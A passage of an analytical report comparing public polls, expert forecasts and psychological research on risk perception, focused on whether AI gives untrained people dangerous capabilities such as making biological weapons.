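Jain's title also changes "likely" to "could", although many more people will agree that something could happen than that it is likely. A poll for Demand Progress, a progressive American advocacy group, also used "could". From 6 to 11 September 2025, the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years (Demand Progress, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults*, 2025). The question's examples were developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, and blackmailing users. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

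The 63% figure does not measure how many people think AI helps people make weapons, because someone who found only the blackmail plausible, or who was thinking of a danger the question did not mention, would also have answered yes. The examples also mix two kinds of threat, since weapons development suggests people misusing AI, while "blackmailing users" suggests an AI system acting against its user. Even Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubts that chatbots can supply tacit knowledge, could answer yes without contradiction.

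Another question in the poll described AI helping someone build a weapon, but it was about who should pay for the damage. Under one option, people harmed by faulty AI recommendations could hold companies liable. Under the other, Congress would protect companies whose AI caused unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". Fifty-nine percent chose liability and 20% chose protection. Since only one option included a frightening example, the result probably overstates support for liability. It also doesn't show how many respondents believed AI could give such help.

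In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with America's technological competition with China, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within the next two decades, including 43% who thought it very likely (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). Foreign governments already have trained hackers and weapons scientists, so the result doesn't show whether people think AI helps beginners. The headline of Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) left out the governments and the time limit, and someone who read only the headline might think Americans expected attacks by terrorists.

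Gallup also asked whether AI would make risks to national security better or worse, and opinion was much more evenly divided. Forty-one percent said worse, 37% said better, 15% expected no real effect and 8% didn't know. Since 87% thought an attack using AI was likely, at least 46% thought so without also thinking that AI would make the risks worse. They may have expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, or expected hostile governments to attack with whatever technology they had.

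### Questions about rules

Polls about regulation also mention biological weapons, usually as part of an argument for a policy. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that supports stronger oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 78% preferred requiring developers to adopt safety measures, including guardrails against the creation of bioweapons, while 8% preferred no regulation of AI systems. A respondent could support the rule as a precaution while thinking it very unlikely that a chatbot would ever help anyone make a weapon.

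Naming the weapons doesn't always seem to increase support. Fifty-nine percent of the same voters supported government testing of AI models for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, while 65% supported a formal safety review in a question that named no weapons. The two questions also presented different arguments from critics, so naming the weapons may not have caused the difference.

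The alternatives offered can matter far more. The institute asked the same voters two questions about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones. 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. An advocate could cite these results as evidence either that most Americans want a ban or that few do.

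In April 2026, YouGov asked 1,082 adult citizens what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do (*AI Usage*, 2026). Of these, 76% said the tools should not be allowed to provide instructions for making weapons, and 7% said they should. More people, 86%, objected to instructions for making illegal drugs. Some respondents may have taken "weapons" to include hunting knives and guns, which Americans can make legally in many cases. Because the question was about permission, people could object to an AI system giving such instructions even if they thought nobody could follow them.

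### Optimism about biosecurity

In 2025, Seismic, an organisation that studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed 10,000 people in the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Asked how AI would affect different areas of life over the next five years, respondents expected the greatest benefit in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention". Many specialists in the earlier surveys, by contrast, thought AI could do exceptional damage in biology.

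Seismic's item combines biosecurity with pandemic prevention. "Biosecurity" includes stopping people from making or releasing dangerous pathogens, which is the subject of the dispute about novices. "Pandemic prevention" also includes spotting natural outbreaks early and developing vaccines, and most people who remember COVID-19 will think of these first. Someone who expects AI to speed up vaccine research and has never considered that it could help an attacker would give the same answer as someone who has considered both and decided that the benefits are larger.

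Some evidence suggests that respondents were thinking mainly of medicine, as they expected AI to improve health care about as much as biosecurity and pandemic prevention. A separate American survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found similar optimism about medical research. Of 1,330 adults interviewed in February and March 2026, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries over the next ten years, while 16% expected a negative effect. The center asked about 13 areas across two surveys, and medical research was the only one where more people expected benefit than harm. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive effect and 69% a negative one.

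Seismic's respondents also ranked biosecurity and pandemic prevention as the second least serious problem today on the list, above only AI. People who think so little about a subject are unlikely to have compared what attackers and defenders could do. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told News From The States that most Americans don't notice biological threats from AI. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with Seismic's ranking.

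People with higher incomes expected AI to benefit biosecurity more than others did, possibly because they like AI more. In Eom and colleagues' survey, 68% of people with incomes of $200,000 or more supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 46% of those with incomes under $35,000. Wealthier people may be better educated and so more likely to have heard the warnings about AI and biosecurity, but income is a poor measure of whether someone has heard of the Virology Capabilities Test.

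Splitting Seismic's item into two questions would remove much of this ambiguity. One could ask whether AI will help doctors and health officials contain natural outbreaks, and the other whether AI will make it easier or harder for a person to cause an outbreak on purpose. People could then express hope about the first and worry about the second without the two views offsetting each other in a single answer.

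### One question for all three groups

The polls so far measured concern or belief, whereas the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, asked for a probability. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, members of the public, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage.

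The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 62% for AI experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. This question was directly about an event, unlike the LEAP scenario question whose results the institute had to rephrase. The institute planned a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, though the number who answer varies from wave to wave.

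The public's estimate was only about half as high as the specialists', which counts against the idea that fear makes ordinary people exaggerate the dangers of AI while experts stay calm. The result is still consistent with the polls that found widespread concern, because a person who sees a 35% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people has good reason to be concerned.

The gap may partly reflect how well people judge the way small yearly risks add up. A constant risk of 4% a year adds up to about 63% by the end of 2050, and 1.7% a year adds up to about 35%. Experts and superforecasters put the chance that such an event would come by 2035, if it came at all, at 50%, which is close to what a constant yearly risk would imply. Superforecasters are practised at this kind of calculation, but members of the public may have had a similar yearly risk in mind without realising how much it adds up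 to over 24 years.

Respondents may also have heard "major AI disaster" and pictured something larger than the question required, such as a disaster from a film, which would have lowered their probability estimates. Many airliner crashes kill more than 50 people, so one software failure in a hospital network or an aircraft could be enough to meet the death threshold. The financial threshold is much higher. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in all of 2025, about a fifth of what a single event would have to cost.

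The public's answers also depend on the question's format. When the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different example probabilities, the median estimate of one existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The effect is probably smaller for an event that people consider fairly likely, but the 35% figure is still less stable than its precision suggests. Educated members of the public also forecast much less accurately than the other groups in the XPT, so their lower estimate is no reason to think the experts are exaggerating.

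This one result does not show that the public is calmer than experts about every danger. The 27% of voters who told The Argument that AI would probably cause extinction seem far more pessimistic than the typical LEAP expert. The LEAP experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

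| Catastrophe occurs by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts gave a 62% chance to an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only 1% to 5% to one that killed a tenth of humanity. Like the public, experts can look alarmed or calm depending on how large a disaster the question describes. A fair comparison between the two groups would require the public's median probability estimate for the larger disaster, which a count of voters who call extinction "likely" doesn't provide.

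### Why the LEAP result says little about novices

Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous and AI-assisted military systems came next. Deliberate weaponisation of AI by people was in a lower tier, along with transport accidents.

A person's estimate of how likely the event is doesn't show whether they think AI helps novices cause harm. The event could involve an infrastructure error with no attacker, military systems, which belong mostly to states, or a cyberattack by a novice, an intelligence agency or an AI agent acting on its own. Someone could put the chance at 70% and still believe that AI gives untrained people no useful help. Someone else could believe that chatbots have made biological weapons much easier to produce, but answer 35% because they think very few people want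 them.

Another question in the wave relates somewhat more directly to how AI affects ordinary criminals. The median expert expected losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly, more than double the 2025 level, and $70 billion, about 52% more, if it progressed rapidly. Many respondents expected deception to drive the increase, through deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalised messages. These tools could let someone with poor English or little technical skill run a convincing fraud. They could also let experienced gangs steal more from each victim, and either change would raise total losses.

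### The question pollsters have not asked

No published poll appears to ask directly whether AI enables untrained people to do dangerous things. The closest is an American survey that the polling firm Public First conducted before most of the laboratory and computer-based trials. The survey, reported in *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), asked how much AI adds to existing risks, which is close to asking about uplift. For dangers ranging from embarrassing videos to human extinction, respondents tended to think AI increased the risk significantly.

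Dupont and colleagues asked people to choose between the view that AI-generated content would make misinformation worse and the view that AI would not change the problem because people could already make fake content. A majority expected AI to make the problem significantly worse. This is a good way to ask about barriers because it makes people compare AI with the tools they already have. But faking a photograph requires much less physical skill than growing a virus, so the answers don't show what people think about biology.

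Respondents' knowledge of AI was also limited. Only 32% were confident they could explain how modern AI models worked. Respondents tended to think AI was good at mathematics and bad at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues considered this almost the opposite of the truth for 2024's chatbots.

A pollster could adapt the method used with the forecasters. Respondents would estimate how many of 100 adults with no laboratory training could complete a described, harmless task in eight weeks with only the internet, and how many could do it with a chatbot as well. Researchers could then compare the expected uplift with Active Site's results. A separate question about how many people would want to cause harm would show whether respondents were worried about skill or motive.

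Most people have never worked in a laboratory, so their answers might be far off, though the virologists' forecasts were also far off. Many people do know what it is like to be a beginner getting help from a chatbot. In YouGov's survey, 34% had used AI to get step-by-step instructions, and in Eom and colleagues' survey, 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

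## Psychological and sociological studies of expert and lay judgment

Since the 1970s, when nuclear power was the main technology in dispute, psychologists have compared how experts and laypeople judge risk. Most of their studies concern dangers such as pesticides, X-rays and car accidents. The findings still suggest who might misjudge what a novice can do with a chatbot, and the forecasts and polls described above can test some of these predictions.

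### What laypeople mean by "risk"

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein helped develop the psychometric paradigm, which uses rating scales to find out what makes a danger seem large. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a community service club, and experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the others to match, so a rating of 200 meant that an item was 20 times as risky as the lowest one.

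The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest item, while the club members put it eighth. Experts rated it much less risky than the other groups did, but rated surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than those groups did. The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' average ratings matched these estimates so closely that "risk" and "yearly deaths" seemed to mean the same thing to them. Lay ratings correlated only moderately with the estimates.

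Ignorance of the death tolls doesn't fully explain this. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) report in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that laypeople could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their risk ratings didn't match their own estimates. In *Rating the Risks*, four factors together predicted the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly: how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' ratings had no relation to dread or to any of the other eight qualities on the questionnaire.

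For nuclear power, respondents' estimates for a disastrous year mattered most. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year.

Lay judgments of risk follow dread more closely than unfamiliarity, though summaries of this research often cite both. When Slovic and his colleagues studied larger sets of hazards, they found three broad factors: dread, how poorly people understood the risk, and how many people it affected. Dread correlated highly with perceived risk, the number of people affected correlated moderately, and poor understanding tended not to correlate highly. Unfamiliarity mattered more for how people interpreted accidents. People saw a small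 accident with a dreaded and poorly understood technology as serious because they took it as a warning of worse to come.

A deliberately caused pandemic would be involuntary, uncontrollable and possibly catastrophic, all qualities associated with dread. The research therefore predicts that people will call AI-assisted biological attacks a serious risk even if they think almost no novice could carry one out. It also predicts that one widely reported near miss would cause alarm out of proportion to the harm it did. Slovic and colleagues made a similar forecast about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. They thought it had enough in common with nuclear power to meet the same opposition if it ever caught the public's attention.

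These ratings show how people respond when a researcher asks them about a danger, which may not reflect how often they think about it. Experiments and a survey on disaster insurance found that people tended not to worry about unlikely hazards at all. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people have a "finite reservoir of concern". This could help explain why the people Seismic surveyed ranked biosecurity and pandemic prevention near the bottom of their list of problems.

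Some of the disagreement over AI may be about what "risk" means. Specialists may use the word to mean the expected number of deaths, while laypeople may use it to mean how terrible the event would be.

### Toxicologists and the people of Portland

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) compared what experts and laypeople believe about how a danger works. They spent almost a year writing questions that were neither too technical for the public nor too simple for specialists, then gave the questionnaire to 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises the study.

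Toxicologists and the public differed most over dose. Toxicologists hold that any substance is poisonous in a large enough amount and that a small enough amount may do no harm. The public tended to see chemicals as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the Portland respondents, and fewer than a quarter of a national sample, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. Forty percent of the public respondents said they did everything they could to avoid chemicals. Yet people did understand that dose matters for prescription drugs.

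The closest equivalent of dose in the AI debate is the amount of uplift. Someone who thinks in all-or-nothing terms will hear that a chatbot answered a question about a virus and conclude that anyone can now make one. If people understand dose better for medicines because they have taken them, regular chatbot users may also be better at judging how much a chatbot helps. No study appears to have tested this.

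Toxicologists and the public were both divided over whether to trust animal experiments. The researchers had expected toxicologists to trust them more, since regulators rely on them to estimate dangers to people. The public trusted a study much more when told it showed that a chemical caused cancer. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995), in *Intuitive toxicology II*, found the same pattern in Canada, where the public had great confidence in animal studies that found cancer and many toxicologists did not.

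AI evaluators make a similar inference when they use a test score to predict what a novice could do in a laboratory. If the parallel holds, the public will find a benchmark more convincing when it indicates danger, and the specialists who know most about such tests will disagree about what it means. The dispute over the Virology Capabilities Test fits the second prediction, but no poll appears to have tested the first.

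Toxicologists' views also varied with their employer, with those in industry seeing chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence in animal tests in general, but tended to have less when a test indicated that a chemical caused cancer. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, likewise found that those in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities. Its respondents disagreed considerably about how toxic a chemical was even when they had read the same technical summary.

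By analogy, scientists at AI companies might trust benchmarks until the results look alarming. But developers have added safeguards after their models scored high, which counts against a simple version of this prediction. The toxicology surveys also can't show whether employers change people's views or whether people who already think chemicals are safe join chemical companies.

### Whether experts judge risk better

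*Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared how experts and laypeople judge risk. It found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the laypeople in social and demographic characteristics that are related to judgments of risk.

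In the Portland survey, men and people with more education were somewhat less concerned about chemicals. A panel of experts with a higher share of men and graduates than the public will therefore probably seem less concerned, even if knowing toxicology makes no difference. Comparisons of forecasters have the same problem. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an Effective Altruism meetup, so differences between their forecasts may not reflect what the experts knew.

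Accuracy is even harder to compare. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, found only one earlier test, by Slovic's group, whose 15 experts came from a mixture of fields. They then tested insurance underwriters, whose job is to assess risks, and university students. They report that both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood, despite problems with the scale of their numerical estimates.

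Using death statistics as the standard also favours anyone who defines risk as yearly deaths and knows the figures. Nobody has such figures for attacks by novices with AI, so specialists would have to rely on judgment. Slovic and colleagues give reasons to doubt that experts are much less overconfident than other people when they do so. In one experiment, they showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. People thought the diagram was about as complete when the researchers had removed half of the causes, and mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience made much the same mistake. A specialist reviewing a model of a biological attack could similarly overlook a route that its builders had left out.

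In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. All seven were judging the same embankment, so their errors may have had a common cause. A panel of specialists assessing one novel threat could likewise share a misconception.

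Expertise improves predictions in some fields. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, attribute the differences between fields to how quickly and clearly people learn whether they were right, and to how predictable the outcome is. Weather forecasters make a forecast every day and know the result within 24 hours. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Clinical psychologists and political commentators get slower and less clear feedback, and they predict only slightly better than novices.

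By this standard, virologists should be good at predicting their own experiments, and nobody should be good at predicting bioterrorism. Cybersecurity specialists are in between because they see many attacks, but not the ones that go undetected. None of these jobs gives people regular practice at predicting what an untrained person will achieve alone with a chatbot.

### The curse of expertise

In 1999, Pamela Hinds published a study of how well people predict the performance of beginners. The task was learning to use a mobile phone, including how to save and erase a voicemail message. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells online training, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated how long a beginner would take. People with moderate experience came closer. Hinds called the experts' error the curse of expertise and tried techniques to correct it, but these had little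 effect on the experts.

Tullis (2023) cites evidence of similar errors in medicine, law, education, business and politics, and uses four experiments to examine the cause. People who don't yet know the answer to a question can use their own difficulty with it to judge how hard others will find it, but they lose this clue once they learn the answer. This would explain why telling experts to remember being beginners doesn't help much.

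People also fail to notice when knowledge makes their predictions worse. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) reports three experiments in which participants earned money by predicting how uninformed people would perform. Participants valued extra information about the task even when it reduced their earnings. Organisers forecasting novices' success could make the same mistake by recruiting only the people who know the laboratory work best.

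The virologists who forecast the results of Active Site's trial greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, with or without AI. Hinds's study predicts an error in this direction.

Hinds's study is an imperfect match for the forecasting survey because she studied the time people need for a short task, whereas the virologists predicted how many people would complete months of work. People with moderate experience predicted best in her study, but the superforecasters, who had the least practical experience, came closest in the survey. The differences between forecaster groups could also be due to chance.

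Experience may also have misled the virologists, even if they had forgotten nothing. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers see how the people they hire perform but not how the people they reject would have performed. Virologists likewise teach students who chose the subject, won a place and stayed, so they don't see the people who would have struggled most. These two explanations suggest different remedies. Data on ordinary beginners would correct this sampling bias, whereas Hinds's results suggest that a specialist's intuitions are harder to correct.

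A former Soviet weapons scientist called an anthrax weapon easy to make until Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked him to go through the steps. The curse of expertise may also have affected his first answer. If so, asking experts to break a task down may work better than asking them to adjust their overall estimate. But nobody could check whether his second answer was more accurate, whereas Hinds could compare experts' estimates with beginners' actual times.

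Experience can lead the same specialist to call a task hard or easy for novices, probably depending on whether they are describing the procedure in detail or quickly estimating who could do it.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people came to believe that nuclear missiles were accurate. Guidance engineers knew how much their accuracy figures depended on assumptions and incomplete tests. Officials who relied on the missiles had more confidence in the figures. Some opponents, including Barry Goldwater, had little confidence in them. Goldwater had long been sceptical of missiles and made their reliability an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

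MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that uncertainty about a technology is high among the people who produce knowledge about it. Uncertainty falls among people who use that knowledge and are committed to the technology or the institution behind it, then rises again among outsiders who distrust that institution or favour an alternative. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the place where people produce the knowledge. MacKenzie drew the graph as a schematic summary of several pieces of research, so it does not measure how deep the trough is.

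The toxicologists fit the left side of the curve fairly well. Many of them doubted the animal studies on which their field depends, while the public trusted those studies once they had found cancer. But the British toxicologists, though unsure about animal studies, were still rather confident that scientists could accurately assess risks to humans. People who produce evidence can know its weaknesses without losing confidence in their profession's overall conclusions.

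Applying the curve to AI requires choosing a specific claim, such as that AI gives novices dangerous skills. The people who produce evidence on this claim run trials, build benchmarks and conduct surveys, and some of them express doubts. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers from their cyber models. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey results came with conditions that *TIME*'s headline left out. MacKenzie would expect the most confidence from policy analysts who use such results to argue for regulation. He would expect the same of analysts who cite Active Site's trial to argue against regulation, although the trial's main result was also compatible with a large uplift.

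Bench scientists produce this evidence only if they also work on AI trials. They are closest to a different claim, that laboratory work is hard to learn. The certainty trough predicts that they will be less sure of this claim than analysts who have read about tacit knowledge. That would be surprising, because people usually assume that those who have tacit knowledge defend its importance most strongly. The virologists' high forecasts of novices' success are at least consistent with the prediction.

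Members of the public fall at different places on the curve. People who distrust AI companies may doubt every assurance that a model is safe, like the outsiders on the right of MacKenzie's graph, while those who use a chatbot every day and like it may be closer to committed users. Most people have probably never considered whether novices can do laboratory work with AI, so the curve may not apply to them, because it describes people who have taken some position on a technology.

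None of the AI studies described here properly tests the certainty trough, because a high probability estimate is not necessarily a confident one. One person may be certain that the risk is 1%, while another says 10% but admits to having almost no idea. To test the trough, researchers would have to ask bench scientists, analysts and laypeople for both a best estimate and a range, then compare the widths of the ranges.

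### When scientists worry more than the public

Experts are sometimes more worried than the public about a technology's risks, so a warning from specialists is not necessarily remarkable. Research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, provides an example. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked the same questions of 1,015 American adults by telephone and 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post. They drew the scientists from about 1,000 of the most cited American researchers in the field, of whom about 40% responded, compared with about 31% of the public sample.

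The scientists were more optimistic than the public about the benefits, including better medical treatment and a cleaner environment, but they were more likely to agree that nanotechnology might cause pollution and new health problems. Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007) reports that more than 30% of scientists and 20% of the public agreed about the health problems. The public was more concerned about the other five dangers listed: loss of privacy, terrorist use, an arms race, job losses and self-replicating robots.

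Scheufele told reporters that the scientists were saying "we don't know" because nobody had done the research. This fits the idea that people close to a technology are more aware of its uncertainties. Scheufele and colleagues add that scientists and officials had been debating the lack of safety research, while press coverage was mostly positive and said relatively little about health risks. The public may therefore have been less worried because the debate hadn't reached them.

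Earlier that year, *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007) compared 375 Swiss laypeople with a convenience sample of 46 experts and found that the public was more concerned. The Swiss and American results may differ because of the countries, the samples or the dangers asked about. In the American survey, which group worried more depended on whether the question was about health or privacy.

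The public was more worried than the scientists about terrorist use, the survey item closest to the dispute about AI and novices. Perhaps scientists worry most about dangers that their training helps them recognise, such as toxicity, while laypeople worry most about what other people might do with an invention. Or the nanotechnology researchers may have known how hard it would be for a terrorist to use their work. The survey had no question about how many people would have the necessary skill, so its results can't separate these explanations.

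### Cultural values

Values may affect specialists' judgments of risk as well as laypeople's. In the Canadian survey, toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their gender, employer and worldview (their general attitudes to society and authority), despite their professional training.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues in his theory of cultural cognition that people tend to accept claims about danger that fit their groups' values and to doubt claims that don't. He places people on two scales, one from egalitarian to hierarchical and the other from communitarian to individualist. In an experiment on nanotechnology published in 2009, Kahan and his colleagues gave some Americans balanced information about its risks and benefits, and gave others hardly any. People with different values disagreed about the risks after reading the information, but differed little without it.

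Cultural cognition predicts that people who distrust large companies will readily believe that chatbots help terrorists, and that people who dislike regulation will readily believe that laboratory skill is a strong barrier. Since few people know much about the question yet, wider publicity could divide the public instead of bringing it closer to the specialists' views. A pollster could test this by measuring people's values and giving only half of them a balanced account of the laboratory trials.

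The theory is harder to apply to specialists who disagree about AI. The Effective Altruism community's values may influence how experts who attend its meetups judge biological risk. But people already worried about pandemics have a good reason to join a community that works on them, which would produce the same association between attendance and concern.

Slovic and colleagues describe a related problem that doesn't depend on group values. People with strong beliefs about a hazard tend to consider new evidence reliable when it agrees with them and dismiss it when it doesn't. Debates about extreme risks changed few minds, as we would expect from this tendency. But some forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after learning the results of Active Site's trial, so at least some people change their estimates when a result is clear and bears directly on their predictions.

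### The same questions about AI

Researchers have rarely asked experts and the public identical questions about AI risks. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in its 2026 survey, in which AI experts thought a major AI-driven event by 2050 was much more likely than the public did. This result does not fit the generalization that laypeople fear new technologies more than experts do.

The result is easier to reconcile with what Slovic's group actually found. The institute asked for the probability of a defined event, so dread affected the answers less than it would affect a rating of "risk". People who knew the technology expected more problems than the public did, as with health and pollution in the nanotechnology survey.

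Older research also supports the suggestion that the public's figure was lower partly because people misjudge how small yearly risks add up. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years, and people in laboratory experiments were more interested in flood insurance when they considered the longer period. About one car trip in 3.5 million ends in a fatal accident, but the risk adds up to about 1% over 50 years of driving, and people who thought about a lifetime of trips were more favourable to seat belts. The researchers in these studies supplied the long-run probability, whereas the institute's respondents had to work it out themselves.

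The nanotechnology survey's contrast between technical failure and misuse may also exist for AI. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors in infrastructure or from cyberattacks, while Americans in the Quinnipiac poll more often feared human misuse than AI agents. However, the forecasters named likely causes of one event, while the public compared two fears. Cyberattacks can also be a form of misuse. Giving both groups the same list of dangers, as the nanotechnology survey did, would allow a fairer comparison.

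That comparison should also vary the wording for the experts. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that presented the same statistics on two lung cancer treatments as chances of either surviving or dying. The share who chose radiation over surgery was 44% with one wording and 18% with the other, and the effect was as strong among physicians as among laypeople. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave much lower estimates of a remote risk when asked for odds instead of percentages. The effect of wording on physicians suggests trying the institute's test on virologists and biosecurity analysts too.
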